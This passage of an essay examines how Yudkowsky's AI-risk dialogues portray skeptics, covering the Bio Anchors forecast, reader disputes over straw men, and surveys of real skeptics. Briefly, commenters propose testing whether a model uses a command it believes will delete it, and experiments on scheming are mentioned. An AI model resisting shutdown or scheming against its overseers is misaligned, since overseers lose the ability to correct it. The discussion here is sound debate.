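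The character also does not defend Moravec. In 1988 most people would have said that AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 compared very well with that, especially if Yudkowsky's own short timelines turned out to be right.

Yudkowsky had some reason to treat the date as more than a limit. The report, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, calls its results "a rough central estimate," neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive. Readers can check this because about half of Karnofsky's reply consists of quotations.

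### What happened to the forecast

By 2026, Cotra's date of about 2050 looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asks why, and finds that most of her method held up surprisingly well. AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centers, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her biggest mistake was about algorithmic progress, the yearly reduction in the computation needed to get the same result.

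She relied mostly on a study of image recognition in which the computation required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, so she used about 30%. Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she had effective computation, the amount available adjusted for better methods, growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold.

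The difference compounds quickly. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, so with constant growth:

years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

This gives about 22 years (2042) at the slower rate, instead of 12 years (2032) at the faster one. John Crox's more careful recalculation, using a later version of the model, gives 2030.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late but mostly wrong about the reason. He expected a new kind of AI to make her calculation irrelevant, and suspected that the GPT design would not improve much beyond GPT-3. Alexander sees no such shift as of 2026, although he counts letting models reason for longer as a smaller change. Karnofsky was right not to expect a new paradigm, but his median of around 2060 was even later than Cotra's. If AGI arrives in 2030, Moravec's date of 2010 will have been about as close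 as Cotra's, and he published it 32 years before she published hers.

The dialogue does briefly discuss the estimate that turned out to be wrong. OpenPhil says the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two or three years, and Eliezer suggests that somebody tuned this figure to produce the thirty-year answer. He then tests it on the past, saying that if it were right, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with methods from before 2017 and only about twice the computation. The blank line comes just after this good question, which Karnofsky's reply doesn't answer either.

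Cotra had come closer to answering it in her report, where she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. A real representative might have admitted this and asked Eliezer for a better number, but the invented OpenPhil only defends the estimate.

### Names, sources and second opinions

In the dialogue on biological comparisons, Yudkowsky wrote Humbali and OpenPhil at the same time and agreed with neither, so comparing them is an unusually direct test of what makes a skeptic better. Humbali gets insults, while OpenPhil wins a concession and has a reply left blank where Yudkowsky didn't know the answer. The difference is partly deliberate, because Yudkowsky meant Humbali to argue badly. But he also had a report to read before he wrote OpenPhil's lines, and he could expect the report's readers to complain if he got those lines wrong.

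Real people also improved the dialogue before publication. Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and brought up predictions that Yudkowsky had made as a teenager in 1999, of superhuman AI by about 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Yudkowsky says at length that he dislikes the argument, but he included it and credited it to Muehlhauser. The scenes with Humbali alone contain no objection as embarrassing to Yudkowsky.

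Simplicia benefited from a sympathetic writer, but Doomimir didn't get similar help until Wentworth joined the discussion. Real critics can reply to a dialogue that misrepresents them, but this is of limited use when the reply appears somewhere else. Karnofsky corrected what the OpenPhil character said only after the dialogue was published, so anyone who read only the dialogue would have misunderstood Cotra's method.

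Readers can improve a skeptic's argument even when the skeptic isn't based on a well-known critic. In the comments on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, one reader wrote a short dialogue with a character called Simon Strawman, who takes GPT-4's agreeable words as proof that it is corrigible. The narrator objects that typing a sentence about shutting a model down isn't the same as shutting it down. Another reader thought Simon's position was needlessly weak and suggested giving the model a command that it believes will delete it, telling it to use the command, and seeing whether it does. Anyone with access to a language model could try this, but nobody can test Trapaucius's claims the same way, because he argues about creatures whose behavior only Yudkowsky can decide.

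## Whether the invented skeptics are typical of real ones

Christiano, Pope and Karnofsky are unusual skeptics. They have thought about AI risk for years, and most people who doubt that AI will kill everyone have probably never read them. The best defense of Yudkowsky's dialogues is that an author who wants to change many minds may do better to answer the objections most doubters make first.

The defense works only if real people often reason like Trapaucius and the Spokesperson, and some of them read the dialogues. Yudkowsky has commented on his intended readers, and his readers have argued at length about whether anybody reasons like his skeptics.

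### Whom Yudkowsky wanted to reach

When a reader of *On Fleshling Safety* wondered in the comments who the target audience was, Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he could tell, a number of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) still hadn't understood that gradient descent doesn't determine what an AI ends up wanting. He said they reply that training gives the AI a reason to want what people intend, and that gradient descent doesn't pick a mind at random. He had little hope of persuading the main proponents of this view, but thought that "maybe the people they propagandize can be rescued."

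This helps the defense in one way, because Yudkowsky had a real argument in mind. Pope and Simplicia both make versions of it, so Trapaucius isn't a hollow man. Klurl also answers the part about randomness directly. He agrees that natural selection filters minds and denies only that the filter is narrow enough.

But someone who points out that gradient descent isn't random has probably read some of the technical debate, so this isn't a beginner's mistake. They would next say that developers choose the training target, and that the model has already learned the relevant concepts from human writing. Trapaucius can't say either, so the story stops just before the reply that its intended readers are most likely to have heard.

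Another reader said that an optimist could use the words of Yudkowsky's comment to mock pessimists for thinking that training an AI on long tasks gives it a reason to develop the coherent motives they fear. This is a serious point, because if training leaves an AI's aims so open, it is harder to be confident that they will be coherent. It does little to weaken premise 2, since an AI with unforeseen aims is already misaligned, but premise 3 needs a separate argument about what long tasks require.

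Many of the intended readers may also not have finished the story, which is 23,000 words long and takes about an hour and a half to read at an ordinary speed. One reader who enjoyed it doubted that many people who could be convinced by a dialogue of "Ayn-Rand length" were still unconvinced. Another liked how Klurl put the disagreement but wanted numbers, because without them the journalist Ezra Klein could just answer that the filter looked strong enough to him.

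### The quarrel over the Spokesperson

Readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue argued about whether anyone really thinks like the Spokesperson. One reader, who had written in defense of more optimistic views, thought the dialogue taught people whom to sneer at more than how to think clearly. This reader objected to its "obvious strawmen," its comparison of optimists to swindlers, and the Scientist's remark that nobody could be foolish enough to expect very capable AI to behave well because weak AI does. The remark is ironic, and Yudkowsky evidently thinks that plenty of people are that foolish.

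A defender replied that the dialogue was about specific arguments they had seen, and had nothing to do with what Pope or the complaining reader had recently written. The defender said they could find people who reason very much like the Spokesperson if they spent a few hours looking, but didn't intend to. Another comment identified the targets as some of the "e/accs," or effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible.

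Somebody else looked for real critics who simply extrapolate from the fact that AI hasn't destroyed the world yet, and found none. A search for "AI risk empiricism" first turned up an essay telling readers to ignore the doomers, then a defense of empiricism based on the philosopher David Hume. The searcher also sampled several issues of a newsletter that regularly collects the views of people who aren't worried about AI, and found Tabarrok's remark about the crib and Jacob Buckman's "I'm Not Worried About An AI Apocalypse."

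The essay based on Hume is much milder than anything the Spokesperson says. It argues that people should distrust strong conclusions about the future reached by argument alone, but that this is no reason to ignore AI safety. Its model of good practice is Anthropic, which accepts that some frightening problems might appear only once AI systems are very advanced. The Spokesperson, by contrast, would never admit that Bankman's investors might face a problem nobody has seen yet.

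This search provides some evidence against the defense, but it didn't draw on a representative sample of skeptics. People who write essays usually argue more carefully than people who dismiss a subject in conversation or in a short post. The defender's impression may be biased in the other direction, since people who defend Yudkowsky in public probably get a disproportionate number of bad replies.

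The dispute resumed after November 2025. One reader still knew of nobody who made the Spokesperson's argument seriously, and asked for examples. This reader didn't think the AI researcher Andrew Ng counted, because Ng had allowed that killer robots could exist in the future. Another reader reported seeing the argument fairly often, and cited the essay by Barnett and colleagues and anybody who uses the phrase "hypothetical risk" to end a conversation about extinction.

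The essay's skeptic, the Spokesperson, is a poor example of a real critic. The Spokesperson dismisses all theorizing as "words words words," whereas Barnett and colleagues take the theory that AIs have alien drives, work out what misbehavior it predicts, and compare this with what people have observed. The reader who had asked for examples made this point and added that a lecture about hidden causes would not answer Barnett and colleagues. They agree with the essay that AI systems have hidden drives but disagree about which ones.

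That reader also suggested two better answers. Aliens who wanted to persuade or threaten people would do it in human language, so the theory of alien drives doesn't predict completely alien behavior. And some of what language models do is pretty strange, such as the "spiritual bliss" that copies of Claude can drift into when they talk to each other. Neither answer appears in the dialogue, which Yudkowsky published 20 months before the essay.

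The phrase "hypothetical risk" is a better example. People who use it this way rarely state a rule, but they behave as if a danger that nobody has observed needs no further answer. Yudkowsky's defender called the Ponzi scheme a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a rule by showing that it has absurd consequences. If people should always trust the record over theories about hidden causes, they should invest with Bankman. One such case refutes the rule, whether or not the Spokesperson is realistic. But the refutation doesn't affect a critic who gives reasons to expect good behavior to continue, because that critic isn't relying on the rule.

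The reader who reviewed the dialogue at length called this problem a possible motte and bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged while benefiting from a bolder one. The reviewer didn't accuse Yudkowsky of doing this deliberately, and thought skeptics may do it too, with a careful, narrow argument for when they are challenged and a cruder one that empiricism shows AI risk is fake.

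The best point in Yudkowsky's favor is that the crude argument may be the one that persuades people, while the careful one only protects it from criticism. If so, somebody ought to answer the crude one. A reviewer who later assessed the dialogue for LessWrong's annual selection of lasting posts wrote that the argument had been going around in public and seemed to have become less common since. The reviewer thought the dialogue might have helped, though it would be hard to know.

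Yudkowsky's choice of label makes the defense harder to accept. The Epistemologist first imagines that "somebody" wants to lift the ban on advanced AI, but soon attributes the bad argument to "the AI-permitting faction." That label covers anyone who opposes a ban, whatever their reasons. It groups Pope's optimism with the Spokesperson's sales pitch, even if Yudkowsky had only a few accelerationists in mind.

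### What skeptics say when somebody asks

Comments under a dialogue come from people who chose to argue about it. Two studies asked people more systematically.

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates (2022) presented the work in a talk, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, and the AI Risk Discussions website later published most of the interview transcripts. In the second study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), people who disagreed strongly about the danger tried to find out why.

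| | Gates's interviews | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the research | February and March 2022 | April and May 2023 |
| Participants | 97 AI researchers | 11 skeptical and 11 concerned people |
| Selection | 92 at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences; 5 on recommendation | Strong disagreement about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 |
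| Method | Individual interviews about arguments for AI risk | Structured discussion between the two groups, with forecasts |

An interview of this kind is the nearest real equivalent of one of Yudkowsky's dialogues. One person presents the arguments for worrying and the other responds, but the skeptic chooses their own words. One reader of the transcripts asked people in AI safety what AI researchers thought of the arguments. They tended to guess that the researchers hadn't thought about them much, but the reader noticed that many of the researchers knew the arguments well and held more nuanced views than that.

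Gates's interviews could make skeptics look more thoughtful than they are. Few people replied to the invitations, and Gates thought that those who did were probably friendlier than average. Friendly people may also be more patient with a strange argument. The invitations did offer payment for an academic study without mentioning AI safety, which should have kept people who already cared about the subject from dominating the sample.

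The interviews also took place more than half a year before ChatGPT's release. They record what researchers thought in early 2022, so they can't show how many now see the good behavior of language models as a reason not to worry.

The participants in the second study were further apart. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), gave 0.12%. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group changed its view significantly after hearing the other side. The main disagreements were about the long-term future of AI and who has the burden of proof. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the study in a journal. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of such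 collaboration, while the earlier report's subtitle also mentioned its "potential."

Neither study sorts people's reasons into the four objections, so neither gives a percentage for each. The closest match is between the dispute over the burden of proof and the demand for testable predictions. A skeptic who considers extinction an extraordinary claim wants unusually good evidence, and will give extinction a very low probability until the worried side provides it. This is a real and apparently important reason for doubt, at least among forecasters. Yudkowsky's characters discuss it, though the Spokesperson turns it into a demand for certainty about a date.

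Several experimental results might be needed to close a disagreement this large. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 208. The long review of the 2024 dialogue suggested that experiments on scheming might change the odds of scheming by a factor of three. If independent results each raised the odds of catastrophe by that factor, five of them would move a typical skeptic from 0.12% to about 23%. One or two would be worth having, but their effect would hardly be noticeable in a debate.

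The forecasters also treat small risks differently from Trapaucius. He claims to have proofs that the fleshlings can't be dangerous, so he sees no reason to spend any fuel on shields. Someone who gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe can't reason that way. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that chance means about 9.6 million expected deaths. Preventing them would justify spending a good deal of fuel, but it wouldn't automatically justify a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

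These studies don't support the idea that most skeptics are like the Spokesperson. They also don't show that most are like Christiano or Pope, because the forecasters were hardly typical doubters and the researchers worked in the field. A representative sample of the public might well include many people who have never thought beyond the record so far. The defense that the Spokesperson's objections are common therefore remains plausible for a popular audience, but there is little evidence that they are common among the effective altruists Yudkowsky wanted to reach.

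### Answers published elsewhere

A second defense is that Yudkowsky answered the stronger objections elsewhere. He argued at length with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, and MIRI published the conversations. A reader could treat the invented dialogues as an introduction and these conversations as more advanced material.

There is a practical argument for dividing the work this way. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, one participant described a habit, common among philosophers, of testing every statement against all the views under discussion, including those the speaker rejects. The habit helps people notice when they have rejected a view by mistake. But it also means that Alice can't talk to Bob without answering everyone else too, because she keeps asking herself what Carol would say. A dialogue that tried to satisfy every critic would be even longer than *On Fleshling Safety*, and probably unreadable.

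The exchanges are good evidence against the charge that Yudkowsky avoids serious opponents. They thoroughly cover two of the four objections, those about continuous progress and messy cognition. The participants also worked hard to find predictions they disagreed on. None of this settled the disputes, but a critic can reasonably ask only for an answer.

However, the exchanges ended in early 2022, so they can't contain an answer to anything critics learned from ChatGPT or GPT-4. Pope and Barnett published their main arguments about language models in 2023. The second defense is weakest for this objection, which *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* and *On Fleshling Safety* are largely about.

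Yudkowsky replied to some of the later criticism, but less thoroughly. One reader of the 2024 dialogue complained that he had found time to write a long chain of straw men but not to read Pope's critiques. Another thought that many of Pope's points were obviously wrong, and that a busy person could fairly ask Pope to sort them out with other commenters first. In a separate discussion, someone argued that Yudkowsky could expect to learn little from one more critic after so much debate with Christiano, Ngo and Shah. But the new critics had evidence from language models released after those debates ended, which makes this argument less convincing.

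Pope joined the discussion and stood by nearly everything in his 2023 essay. Yudkowsky had invited critics to respond to one item of their choice from his essay "A List of Lethalities", and Pope said he had done so in another post and received no answer. Yudkowsky remembered answering Pope's strongest point, then corrected himself, saying that the point he had answered was about the podcast interview, not the list. Pope said he didn't hold the silence against Yudkowsky, since he hated arguing on the site too.

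### Readers who see only the dialogue

The two defenses excuse much of how Yudkowsky writes his skeptics. He was entitled to answer bad arguments that real people make, and to exaggerate them when he wanted to show that a rule of reasoning fails. He also had no duty to repeat the 2021 debates in every story. Anyone who concludes from Trapaucius that Yudkowsky has never heard a better objection is wrong.

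An introduction to AI risk can honestly leave out the better objections only if readers know that they exist. Even sympathetic readers have noticed that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks more advanced material. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris calls the book's first two sections the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but warns that it leaves out counterarguments he considers critical. Another reader, who shares the book's pessimism, found that the replies to some natural objections, such as that models learn from a great deal of data about human values and that current models seem fairly well aligned, depended on arguments that weren't in the book, and wanted a more advanced sequel.

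Yudkowsky could easily have fixed much of this. The long review suggested that people who refute bad arguments should mention when better arguments sound similar, much as scientists describe the limits of their results. He had done something like this in 2021, when the character Eliezer denied that Open Philanthropy argued like Humbali, and he could have added a similar sentence about the AI-permitting faction to the 2024 dialogue. The reader who searched for real examples also asked Yudkowsky to link to the arguments he was answering, which would have let anyone check whether he had described them fairly.

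He could also have borrowed from real skeptics. By the time he published the 2024 dialogue, Gates's team had released 83 transcripts in which AI researchers explain their doubts, and Lukas Trötzmüller had turned the common views into an interactive guide. The guide argues for worrying, and people who think the risk is serious wrote its counterarguments, but the skeptical views in it come from actual skeptics.

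The comments under a dialogue supply some of what it lacks, but only to people who read them. The user habryka copied the 2024 dialogue to LessWrong with Yudkowsky's permission, so people who had read it elsewhere could easily have missed the quarrel in the LessWrong comments. Near the end of the dialogue itself, the Epistemologist recommends two works to the Scientist, but both are by Yudkowsky.
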